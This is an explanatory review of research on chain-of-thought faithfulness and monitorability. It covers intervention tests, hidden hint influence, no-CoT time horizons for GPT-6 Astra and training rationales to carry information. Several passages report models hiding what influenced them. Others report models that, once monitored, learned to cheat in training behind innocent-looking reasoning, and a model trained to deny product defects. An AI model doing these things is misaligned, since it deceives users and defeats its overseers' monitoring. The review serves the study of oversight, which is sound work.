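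How much the answers depended on the rationale had little to do with whether the rationale helped. LogiQA ranked second for dependence, although rationales raised accuracy on it by only one point. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion task, rationales lowered accuracy by almost five points, yet the answers depended on them more than they did on four tasks where rationales helped.

Filler brought no gain, as in the dots experiment by Wei and colleagues, and paraphrasing made almost no difference. The filler result may not hold for every model, since Barez and colleagues cite later work by Pfau and colleagues in which suitably trained models used meaningless tokens to solve problems they had otherwise failed.

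Model size also mattered. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a rationale more often than the 175-billion one did. On addition problems, changes were less likely with larger models and easier sums. This is probably because a model that can already answer a question depends little on the written steps. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how much weight each test deserves, because they had no independent record of what went on inside the model.

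### What the edits can miss

Current reasoning models write hundreds of steps, many of which repeat or check earlier ones. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), removing a single step or replacing it with filler seldom changed the answer, because the model could recover it from the other steps. An unchanged answer therefore shows that the model didn't need that step, but it may still have needed the rationale as a whole.

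An unchanged answer after an inserted mistake can even be a sign that the model used the text carefully. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that reasoning models often expressed doubt after a disruption and then returned to correct reasoning. Inserting a false fact made their rationales 45% to 83% longer, depending on its position. If a model's rationale disputes a false sentence, the model has evidently taken that sentence into account, but under the 2023 test the unchanged answer would count as a sign that it had not.

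The same study revises the paraphrase result. Rewording reasoning models' rationales made the models less accurate, apparently because it removed the expressions of doubt that prompt a model to correct itself. This shows that a rationale's style can matter as well as its content, though it isn't evidence of a secret code.

A changed answer is ambiguous too. Barez and colleagues point out that an edited rationale may look unlike anything the model would write, and that the model may change its answer for that reason alone. Cutting steps also removes information, whatever role the steps played. *CRoS* (2026) describes side effects of rewarding models for high scores on these tests. Models rewarded for changing their answers after a cut wrote less informative rationales, which often never derived the answer, so the answer came closer to a guess. Models rewarded for changing their answers after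 an inserted mistake explored and corrected themselves less.

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked the tests against human judgment. Two experts labelled more than 1,000 rationales from four models as faithful or unfaithful. The researchers scored each test by F1, which combines how many of the unfaithful rationales it catches with how many of the rationales it flags are unfaithful. Averaged over the four models, mistake insertion beat random guessing by 27 points on algebra, 11 on factual questions, 9 on logic and 4 on biology. Shen and colleagues explain that the test works when each step feeds the next, as in algebra, and fails when the altered step is peripheral.

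An AI judge that read the whole rationale did better than mistake insertion in 15 of 16 comparisons. But the experts based their labels on visible signs such as skipped steps, which the judge could also see. Neither method has been compared with what the models computed.

### Sufficient, complete and necessary

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, set out what such tests should establish. A prompt P can influence the answer A through the rationale R, or directly, bypassing it. They require three things of a faithful rationale:

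- It is *sufficient* if the uncertainty about the answer given the rationale, written H(A | R), is low. Someone who reads only the rationale can tell what the answer will be.
- It is *complete* if I(P; A | R) is close to zero. This quantity is the information that the prompt still adds about the answer once the rationale is known.
- It is *necessary* if the answer causally depends on it, so that altering the rationale alters the answer.

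Take the TV question again and add a line to the prompt, "A professor thinks the answer is C." The model answers C and never mentions the professor. Its rationale could take either of these forms:

| | The rationale correctly reaches 7.2% | The rationale miscalculates and reaches 4.67% |
|---|---|---|
| **Sufficient?** | No. A reader would expect D | Yes. A reader would expect C |
| **Complete?** | No. Only the professor's line makes C predictable | Yes. After the rationale, the line adds nothing |
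| **Necessary?** | No, if the model still answers C when someone alters the sum | Yes, if the model answers D when someone corrects the sum |

The rationale that reaches 7.2% fails all three tests. The one that reaches 4.67% passes them all, so its answer depends entirely on the written steps, even though their arithmetic is wrong. The professor's remark may have caused the error. If so, the rationale is also incomplete in Barez and colleagues' sense, because it doesn't mention the professor.

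According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an answer that depends only on the written steps doesn't guarantee that the steps reflect the model's actual thinking, and the steps can reflect that thinking even when the answer doesn't depend on them alone. For example, a model might write down exactly how it solves an easy sum and still give the right answer if someone deleted the working.

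Something like the 4.67% case does occur. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava had models write rationales for questions with a hint, and selected ones that didn't mention it. They then moved these rationales to the same questions without the hint. Let p(x, r) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer to question x after rationale r. The effect that travels through the text is

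p(question without hint, rationale written with hint) − p(question without hint, rationale written without hint).

When the hint was a professor's opinion, this effect differed reliably from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. For Llama-3-8B, it exceeded the hint's direct effect on two of the sets. When the hint was an answer in the question's metadata, the direct effect was generally larger. The AI judge that looked for mentions of the hint found only 31% of them, so some of the rationales counted as not mentioning the hint probably did.

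Asking a model whether its written steps influenced its answer is not a reliable way to find out. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted a sentence at the start of models' thinking text, which led them to leave out something they would normally include. When asked about the omission, the models tended not to disclose the influence of the inserted text.

Jia and colleagues measure the three properties without planting anything. For sufficiency, they calculate how uncertain a second model is about the answer after reading the rationale. The 7.2% rationale would pass this test as defined, because the second model would be confident in the wrong option. For the other two properties, they either block the model's access to the prompt or the rationale when it answers, or calculate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each.

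They checked the measures on Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, using questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and the DeepSeek model in 54.3%. Qwen also did better on the uncertainty and sensitivity measures, but the DeepSeek model did better on the necessity measure, which is based on blocking the rationale. This is modest support, since any measure would put two models in the right order half the time by chance.

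They also trained a model on maths problems without hints, so that only the rationale's tokens contributed directly to its parameter updates. When the researchers later added wrong hints, the model followed them about as often as a normally trained model did. However, about 90% of its rationales in those cases showed traces of the hint, while the rate for the normally trained model fell during training.

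### Answers that the model holds before the text shows them

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished rationale. The first was early answering. The second was a probe, a small classifier trained to read the answer from the model's internal activity. In the third, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and identified the answer it indicated, if any. When the probe can predict the answer long before a reader can, they call the text in between "performative".

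On MMLU, where most questions mainly require recall, the probe and early answering were accurate almost from the start, and the reader caught up later. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved roughly together. The researchers measured performativity as the difference in how fast the probe and the reader improved. Performativity was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS-120B. Only DeepSeek-R1 shows a clear difference between writing for show on easy questions and actual reasoning on hard ones. GPT-OSS seems to have written a fair amount for show on the hard questions too.

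In one MMLU example, DeepSeek-R1 had to say what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted the final answer with over 90% confidence before the model wrote its first sentence. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

Much of the reasoning text made little difference to accuracy. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95% saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the original accuracy.

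But a confident probe doesn't prove that the remaining text has no effect on the answer. On a question about Python 3, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer based on Python 2. At step 38, the model identified the difference between the versions and changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed with it. If the researchers had stopped the model when the probe reached 90%, they would have kept the wrong answer and might have assumed that the remaining steps would not have changed it.

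Backtracking and sudden realizations only partly indicate which text reflects real reasoning. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU rationales, they made up 2.0% of steps where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5% elsewhere. The abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts seems too strong for a twofold difference. Readers can't safely assume that a model's answer was still undecided when it appears to reconsider.

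### Steps that look important and steps that are

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of individual steps without editing them. They stopped a model just before a step and had it finish the problem 50 times, then did the same just after the step. The step's "advantage" is the change in how often the model reaches its original final answer. They called a step consequential if they could be 95% sure that this change exceeded 10 percentage points.

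In one geometry solution, the model wrote a step about a possible error in the problem setup and, later, a step about a possible error in the coordinates of point A. Only the later one made a difference, although the two look equally important. It uncovered a sign error and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

Few steps had an effect like that. When Qwen3-1.7B solved maths problems with its thinking mode off, about 1.8% of its steps were consequential, and the share was even lower with thinking on. Du and colleagues then tested whether other AI models could pick out these steps. The results may not carry over to human readers. The best model not trained for this task, Qwen3.6-27B, scored about one-ninth of the maximum possible given the measurement noise.

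Training on labelled examples helped, but unevenly. The trained readers reached about half the possible score on solutions with wrong answers, but only 10% to 20% on correct solutions, where knowing which step solved the problem would be most useful. The wrong solutions may have been easier, because in many of them the decisive step was an answer at the very end.

The other 98% of the text may still include steps the answer depends on. If the model would write a certain step in any continuation, that step has an advantage of zero, even if the answer logically requires it. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a logical expression whose parts the model must evaluate before it can evaluate the whole. Their measure identifies where a solution could have gone differently, which is useful but narrower than what most people mean by importance.

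They also ran the test with a planted hint. Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking on, judged whether the writer of a story about a personal dispute was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its rationales contained a consequential step. With a hint that the writer was not in the wrong, only 15% did. In most cases, the hint seems to have determined the answer before the model wrote anything. Steps that mentioned the hint were rarely consequential either, so a rationale can disclose an influence that did not act through the written steps.

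### The case against rationales as explanations

Barez and colleagues conclude from evidence of this kind that rationales are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They argue mainly that rationales are not sufficient, because a single line of text can't cover all of a Transformer's parallel computation. In a variant of their triangle example, a model calculates the third side as 16 cm when it should be 13, then uses 13 in the next step without noting the change. The final answer is right, but following the written steps would give a different one.

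Another of their examples is weaker because it concerns an explanation given after the answer, whereas the paper is about text written before it. Researchers who examined the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it added 36 and 59 partly by looking up approximate sums. When they asked for its method, the output described carrying digits, as taught in school.

The claim that rationales are not *necessary* has less support. In principle, one could explain a model from its internal activity alone, but Barez and colleagues concede that the detailed methods for doing this scale poorly and that the less demanding ones give only coarse results. Many users will have no explanation other than the rationale.

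This makes it tempting to rely too much on rationales. By the paper's count, 217 of 1,000 chain-of-thought papers from 2024 and 2025 have methods or safety arguments that would fail if the rationales were unfaithful. The same was true of 14 of 35 medical papers. GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts, so the overall figure is an estimate.

Barez and colleagues still recommend rationales for communication and monitoring. In their example of communication, a model copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data but justifies it with textbook medicine. The doctor can check that reasoning against the patient, even if it doesn't describe how the model reached the diagnosis. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) similarly credits models with producing useful reasons, but not with explaining their decisions. The doctor could be misled, however, by taking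 the textbook reasoning as evidence that the model will be right about the next patient. A model that copies from similar cases may fail on an unusual one, and its rationale could look just as good.

A rationale can be incomplete and still be useful for monitoring, but it must show some sign of any misconduct, not just sound convincing. Such a sign is likely to appear when the model can't do the task without writing down steps, as METR found with its hard clues. Barez and colleagues accept this and cite Baker and colleagues, who caught models cheating in training by reading their rationales. But when Baker and colleagues made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, the models learned to cheat while writing innocent-looking text.

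A monitor can act on an incriminating sentence without knowing whether the rest of the rationale is faithful. A rationale without suspicious sentences is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, especially on easy questions, where the model may have its answer before it writes any steps.

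## Models that solve hard problems without writing the steps

How much a rationale can reveal depends on which questions a model finds easy, and that changes as models improve. In their 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's reasoning appears in its text at all. One is necessity: the model can't do the task without writing. The other is propensity: it could answer straight away but tends to think out loud anyway. (Jia and colleagues use "necessity" for something narrower, namely whether a given answer depended on a given rationale.)

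A model that writes out the carrying when it adds 36 and 59 probably does so from habit, and training could remove the habit without making the answer less accurate. But on a long competition problem, the model needs the written steps as working memory.

Korbak and colleagues call this transparency fragile. Reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers may let rationales drift away from readable English. Rewarding shorter or more presentable rationales may make the rationales less accurate. Developers could also adopt architectures that do long reasoning in internal numbers instead of text. Even without such changes, fewer tasks will require writing as models learn to do more in a single pass. They say it is unclear how much of the success in reading rationales has come from models needing to write out their reasoning, and how much from models tending to do so even when they don't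 need to. The usual faithfulness tests don't separate the two, so they recommend measuring how well models reason without writing.

### Measuring difficulty in human minutes

Researchers now express this ability as a "time horizon". They collect problems, estimate how long each one takes a person, and make the model answer with no rationale. They then fit a curve to the results:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

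Here P(t) is the chance that the model solves a problem that takes a person t minutes, and s sets how steeply that chance falls as t increases. The horizon h is the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures problem difficulty, not how long the model runs.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. On competition mathematics, AISI estimated its horizon at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). AISI warned that the estimate might be too high because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

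AISI published a broader study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), on 2 December. According to a Chinese news report on it, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra can solve problems without writing the steps that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for the models tested before it. The two pairs of figures differ, but both show a roughly seven- to ninefold increase. In the study, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that many of the properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

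*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* covers more than mathematics. Its researchers ran Astra on 37 benchmarks from their earlier study, *Think Fast*, and told it to give the answer as the very first token of its reply. It produced no hidden reasoning tokens. These are some of the scores without a rationale:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
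| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 64% | 89% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (finding the rule behind a grid puzzle) | 28% | 92% |
| Chains of look-ups, up to ten long | 63% | 100% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grids) | 3% | 15% |

The two models had different prompts, but that is unlikely to explain gaps of 40 or 60 points. The look-up task is the strongest evidence that models can solve hard problems without writing the steps, because each step depends on the one before, and such tasks were thought to require written reasoning. The Sudoku and KenKen results show that many problems still require it.

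These scores were hard to convert into a time horizon because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, leaving too few hard problems to show where its success falls off. A fit to the 31 short-answer benchmarks gave 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with problems that take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. The estimate fell to 18.7 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks where Astra scored near the maximum gave 9.2 minutes instead. They settled on a range of 8 minutes to an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. When a commenter asked what justified the assumed zeros, the researchers replied that Astra already does badly on some much shorter puzzles. That is reasonable, but the estimate still depends heavily on imaginary problems, so the scores in the table are firmer evidence.

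A horizon is also a poor measure of reliability. On the 18.7-minute curve, s is 0.554, so Astra reaches 80% success only on problems that take a person about 1.5 minutes. On one-hour problems it would succeed about a third of the time. Anyone who needs a correct answer would still want the model to write out its steps on most of these problems.

The researchers also repeated the filler experiment, in which Lanham and colleagues had found no gain. Listing the numbers from 1 to 500 after the question raised Astra's accuracy by 12 points on competition mathematics and about 4 points on GPQA-Diamond, but its performance fell on one numerical test of strategic behaviour. The gains must come from computation that the text doesn't show, presumably because the extra tokens give the model more places to compute in parallel.

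### What makes the steps less necessary

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026, looks for the causes by tracking two measures through the stages of building a model. "No-CoT capability" is how well the model reasons without a rationale, and "CoT controllability" is how well it follows instructions about its rationale, such as leaving out specified content. In AISI's September tests, Astra followed such instructions in 93% of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%, though control weakened considerably over longer reasoning.

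OpenAI found that models whose base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts unseen text better, are better at reasoning without a rationale than other models. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Some architectural changes also improved reasoning without a rationale. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase controllability.

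OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies. A model may still write out honest steps for a problem it could solve without them, and it may never reshape its rationale unless asked, even if it can. No-CoT capability measures how much less a model needs to write out its reasoning, which Korbak and colleagues call necessity, but not whether it still tends to do so, which they call propensity. OpenAI still concludes that rationales will become a poorer basis for monitoring as models become more intelligent. The perplexity result is the most worrying because pretraining is designed to lower perplexity.

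### The dispute over Astra

The argument began shortly before Astra's release, when The Information reported that OpenAI had used a new technique that might make the model's reasoning less visible. *Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026) accused the company of being about to cross a safety red line and cited Korbak and colleagues' paper in support. OpenAI disputes the report. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), the company says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was unintentional and the thinking has not moved into a hidden layer.

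OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was in an odd position. As Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out, he had co-written the 2025 paper, which asked developers to evaluate and report exactly this property. Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, conceded that OpenAI's ability to rely on reading rationales was "progressively diminishing". He gave three causes:

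- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so it is harder to leave the reasoning itself alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining makes them much smarter even when they write nothing.

Both sides therefore agree that Astra's rationales reveal less, but they disagree about why. Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 paper, had by then worked on the problem at OpenAI. He attributed the drop to "a jump in intelligence" rather than to changes in architecture or direct training pressure on rationales. The essay *astra is hard to monitor* doubts that this fully explains the drop. Based on Astra's general capabilities, the essay's author would have expected a horizon of 5 to 9 minutes, not 30. The *Think Fast* researchers were also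 surprised, since their median forecast, using data up to April 2026, was that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

The essay mainly attributes the result, tentatively, to "recurrent depth", a design that runs some layers repeatedly so that the model can take more steps before it produces a token. It says that Astra uses only a small amount of this and that OpenAI considers the damage minimal. An architectural explanation is possible in principle, since some architecture changes in OpenAI's November study improved reasoning without a rationale. But a result far above the trend could also come from an unusually good pretraining run, or partly from contaminated test problems, and the public evidence doesn't settle the cause. The cause matters because a developer can drop a layer design, whereas a side effect of better pretraining would return with every stronger model. The essay makes much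 the same point, and its author would prefer the decline to be OpenAI's fault because then it could be fixed.

The reasoning Astra does write is also somewhat harder to read. AISI found its raw reasoning generally understandable, but more compressed than GPT-5.6 Sol's and with more unclear phrases.

### Training rationales to carry more information

If models need to write less, developers could still try to strengthen the habit. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model for rationales that carry information about its output. Call the prompt X, the rationale Z and the output O. They maximize the conditional mutual information

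I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

which is how much the rationale reduces the uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt. Jia and colleagues' test of completeness runs the other way and asks what the prompt still adds once the rationale is known.

To estimate this quantity, the researchers have the model write n rationales and outputs for the same prompt x. They then check how probable each output is after its own rationale, compared with its average probability after all n of them. For output oᵢ, with |oᵢ| tokens, the reward is

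rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) · Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

where π is the probability that the model assigns. Suppose there are four rationales and the output is the single letter C. If C has a probability of 0.9 after its own rationale and 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others, the average is 0.5 and the reward is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. If C has a probability of 0.9 whichever rationale comes first, the reward is log 1 = 0, because the rationale made no difference.

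The training includes two safeguards. The reward concentrates on the least informative 75% of rationales, so the model can't raise its score just by improving the good ones. A penalty based on χ² divergence limits how much the model can change which output follows a given rationale, which discourages it from giving ordinary words a private meaning.

Under the formula, a rationale consisting only of "the answer is C" could score as well as a full derivation. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, shows that mutual information is necessary but not sufficient for monitoring, partly because a reader may fail to extract the information in the rationale. So it matters that Anwar and colleagues also checked the text itself.

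They first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter rationales, which made the rationales less complete. An AI judge scored the rationales from 0 to 4 on how much of the necessary reasoning they contained and how readable they were. On GPQA-Diamond, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the savings in length. It also recovered 42% of the loss on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 24% on AIME, a mathematics competition, although the model had not trained on either. These gains are small in absolute terms, about 0.18 points on GPQA-Diamond.

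The method also helped DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose rationales had not been degraded. GPT-4.1-nano read the model's unfinished rationales for harmful requests and predicted whether the reply would be safe. The method raised the accuracy of these predictions from 60.5% to 70.2% on HarmBench, where guessing would give 50%, and by 3 and 5 points on two other sets of requests.

Some of the improvement came from changes in behaviour rather than franker accounts of the same behaviour. One version of GPT-OSS-120B had learned to deny defects in a company's products. After the new training, it denied them in 24.5% of the relevant conversations, down from 55.6%, and mostly disclosed them instead. Anwar and colleagues call this "replacement". They use "revelation" for cases where the model behaves as before but its rationale now shows what it is doing. Replacement is welcome here, but it makes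 it harder to judge how well the method exposes reasoning.

The evidence is weakest on whether the written steps came to matter more. Anwar and colleagues used Du and colleagues' test to count the rationales with at least one consequential step. When GPT-OSS-20B judged personal disputes with a hint in the prompt, the share of such rationales rose from 24% to 32%, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. The average rationale also grew from 35 sentences to 78, and the proportion of consequential steps fell. For the shortened GPT-OSS-120B, both the share and the proportion rose on GPQA-Diamond, again with overlapping intervals. The researchers have not tried the method on a model with close to Astra's ability to answer without writing the steps.

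## Which tasks gain from a rationale and which lose

Writing out the steps can improve or worsen a model's performance, depending on the task, even when the model can solve the problem without them. The first studies to identify which tasks benefit used text-only questions and mostly models from 2024 or earlier.

### Text-only questions

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) first reviewed published results. They searched all 4,642 papers from three conferences in 2024 and found 110 that compared rationales with direct answers, for a total of 1,218 comparisons. On average, rationales raised accuracy by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network, by 12.3 on mathematics and by 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.1% without a rationale and 56.8% with one.

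They then tested 14 models themselves on 20 datasets, with these average accuracies:

| Kind of question | Direct answer | With a rationale | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | +27.6 |
| Symbolic tasks and formal logic | 45.2% | 56.1% | +10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | +4.2 |
| Everyday reasoning in several steps | 58.3% | 60.3% | +2.0 |
| Common sense | 74.8% | 75.7% | +0.9 |

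The reported gain for mathematics is probably an underestimate. It is averaged over four datasets, including GPQA, where every model scored between 18% and 28% both with and without a rationale, about what guessing would give. On the other three, the average score rises from about 22% without a rationale to 59% with one.

Much of the gain on knowledge questions also came from mathematics. When Sprague and colleagues separated the MMLU questions by whether the question or the model's output contained an equals sign, those with one accounted for as much as 95% of the improvement. The test is crude, but it suggests that the gain depends more on calculation than on knowledge. Users can't apply it to decide in advance whether to ask for a rationale, because it relies partly on the model's output.

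Sprague and colleagues separated planning a solution from carrying it out to find out what the written steps contribute. In one problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says Courtney overstated the number by 20%. The model first wrote a plan as a short Python program. Then the model either gave the result at once or worked through the program step by step, or the researchers ran the program on a computer. On many datasets, having a plan alone brought only a small part of the gain. Working through the plan brought much more, and running the program usually gave the best results. Rationales therefore seem to help mainly by keeping track of intermediate results, which fits Korbak and colleagues' description of them as working memory.

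Later studies found a similar pattern. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), rationales added about 60 points on two sets of maths problems but only 3.2 on MMLU and 1.4 on school science, averaged over three models. On a programming test, one model lost 28.7 points and another gained 23.2. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 with thinking on and off on 1,037 law school admission test questions. Thinking added 3.9 points on logical reasoning and 0.2 on reading comprehension. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) cites a benchmark with 72 subject areas where thinking brings little or no benefit.

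Thinking can also lower accuracy on text tasks. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters, such as recognizing palindromes. With one example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 without thinking and 0.819 with it. Gemma4-31B scored about the same either way. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that thinking helped with questions about what a speaker means but hurt on some trick questions, where the first intuition is sometimes right.

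Switching thinking off doesn't always produce a direct answer, which complicates comparisons between answers with and without a rationale. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), an AI judge found reasoning in 92% to 100% of the outputs that Qwen3 models wrote with thinking off. On one set of competition problems, Qwen3-8B wrote 4,062 tokens on average in this mode. Comparisons that ask a reasoning model to think step by step have a similar problem, because the model usually does so anyway. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that this request brought such models only marginal gains and took 20% to 80% more time.

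### Tasks where verbal thinking makes people worse

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used psychology to look for tasks where rationales do harm. They expected a rationale to hurt when thinking in words makes people worse at the task and the reason for this also applies to models.

One of Liu and colleagues' cases is "verbal overshadowing". In a 1990 experiment by Schooler and Engstler-Schooler, people who described a face became worse at recognizing it. Liu and colleagues explain that people perceive a face mostly through the arrangement of its parts but tend to describe the parts one by one. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler did not find the effect with a spoken statement, which is easy to put into words, but later studies found it with other things people perceive.

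For their version, Liu and colleagues generated 500 problems with artificial faces. The model saw one face and had to find the same person among five candidates. All the faces in a problem matched in race, gender, age group, eye colour, and hair length, colour and type, so a description such as "a young woman with long, curly brown hair" would fit every candidate.

| Model | Direct answer | With a rationale | Change in points |
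|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.0% | 29.6% | −14.4 |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 51.2% | −12.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.0% | 54.6% | −11.4 |
| InternVL2 26B | 9.2% | 6.0% | −3.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8% | 94.8% | −3.0 |
| InternVL2 Llama3 76B | 15.8% | 13.8% | −2.0 |

All six models did worse with a rationale, although the last drop could easily be due to chance. The two InternVL2 results mean little because guessing would give 20%, and the weaker models often answered that all the images showed the same person. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost three points, which more than doubled its error rate, from 2.2% to 5.2%.

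The comparison with people is loose because people in the original experiment had to remember the face, while the models had every image in their context when they answered. The test is also close to a worst case for rationales, because the researchers matched the faces on the features a description would mention.

The other two tasks where they expected harm used text. In one, the model was given 15 made-up words that followed hidden rules and judged whether a new word followed them too. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% with a rationale, and six of the seven other models tested both ways also did significantly worse. The paper's most quoted figure, a drop of 36.3 points, compares GPT-4o answering directly (94.0%) with the reasoning model o1-preview (57.7%) on a smaller set of problems. GPT-4o scored only about 62.5% on those problems with a rationale, so the difference between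 the models probably explains little of the drop.

In the other text task, models learned to sort ten vehicles into two groups over repeated rounds with feedback. One feature predicted the group for 80% of the vehicles, and each vehicle had a different colour. GPT-4o needed 2.9 rounds on average when answering directly and 12.5 with a rationale. With a rationale, its accuracy stalled at around eight out of ten even though the right answers from earlier rounds were in its context, probably because it kept relying on the feature that predicted only 80% of the groups.

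Liu and colleagues also chose three tasks on which thinking makes people do worse, for reasons that shouldn't apply to models. With a rationale, GPT-4o rose from 53.2% to 93.9% on one of three sets of logical contradictions, but Gemini 1.5 Pro lost about five points on two of them. Both Claude models got better with rationales at choosing the best of four apartments from long lists of features. Rationales didn't reliably change any model's performance on a question about tilting cups of water, which came with a picture. Liu and colleagues wrote in the 2024 version of their paper that rationales had no negative effects on these three tasks, but in the 2025 version they more accurately call the effects mixed.

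Their method seems to find harmful cases more often than a general search. They compared 50 of their results with 378 from Sprague and colleagues and found significantly more losses, and larger ones, among their own. But the second condition requires a judgment about why people fail, which others could make differently. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea behind the made-up words to tests of social bias and reports important limits to it.

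### Twelve tasks with images

Jin and colleagues tested a much broader range of questions about images, with 14 ordinary models and eight reasoning models. Their comparison of direct answers with rationales covers 13 of the ordinary models, from Gemma-3-4B to GPT-4.1. These are the average changes in points when the models wrote a rationale:

| Perception task | Change | Inference task | Change |
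|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | −4.8 | Mathematics | +6.1 |
| Locating an object ("visual grounding") | −4.6 | Comparing several images | +4.9 |
| Knowledge questions about an image | −3.3 | Science | +2.9 |
| General benchmarks | +0.5 | Logic puzzles | +1.9 |
| Reading text in an image | +0.8 | Spatial questions | +0.6 |
| Resisting illusions and false suggestions | +1.1 | Algorithmic puzzles | +0.2 |

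The largest gains were on inference tasks and the largest losses on perception tasks, but half of the perception tasks showed no loss. Most tasks had only 200 questions, and each model answered each question once, so changes of about one point could easily be noise.

Whether a rationale helps may depend on how well words can capture what the model needs from the picture. It is easy to write down a letter on a hat without losing anything, but hard to do the same for the exact edges of a pink shirt. When comparing several images, models tended to describe each one and then reason from the descriptions. This works if the descriptions include the difference needed to answer the question. It would fail on the faces used by Liu and colleagues, because the descriptions would be nearly identical.

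Knowledge can also make up for poor perception. In one example, GPT-4.1 had to say whether two tiles in a picture were the same colour. In its rationale, it first wrote that one looked much darker, then recognized the picture as a famous optical illusion and correctly concluded that the tiles were the same shade. It probably remembered the answer rather than working it out from the image.

### How a task can gain although the model sees less well

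One of the algorithmic puzzles shows a 3 × 3 grid of fresh and rotten kiwis. Every minute, the rot spreads to neighbouring fruit, and the question is how many minutes pass before no fresh kiwi is left. In Jin and colleagues' example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed the contents of all nine cells, worked out which kiwis would rot in each minute, and correctly answered 2. Writing out these steps makes the rot easier to track, but misreading one cell could make the answer wrong.

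To see how these effects combine, let s be the chance that the model perceives the relevant facts correctly, and t the chance that it infers the right answer once it has them. Ignoring lucky guesses, accuracy is s on a pure perception task and s × t on a mixed one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that writing a rationale lowers s from 0.85 to 0.80 but raises t from 0.5 to 0.9 for a hard inference and from 0.95 to 0.97 for an easy one.

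| Task | Direct answer | With a rationale | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| See one fact | 85% | 80% | −5 |
| See one fact, then make a hard inference | 0.85 × 0.5 = 42.5% | 0.80 × 0.9 = 72% | +29.5 |
| See one fact, then make an easy inference | 0.85 × 0.95 = 80.8% | 0.80 × 0.97 = 77.6% | −3.2 |
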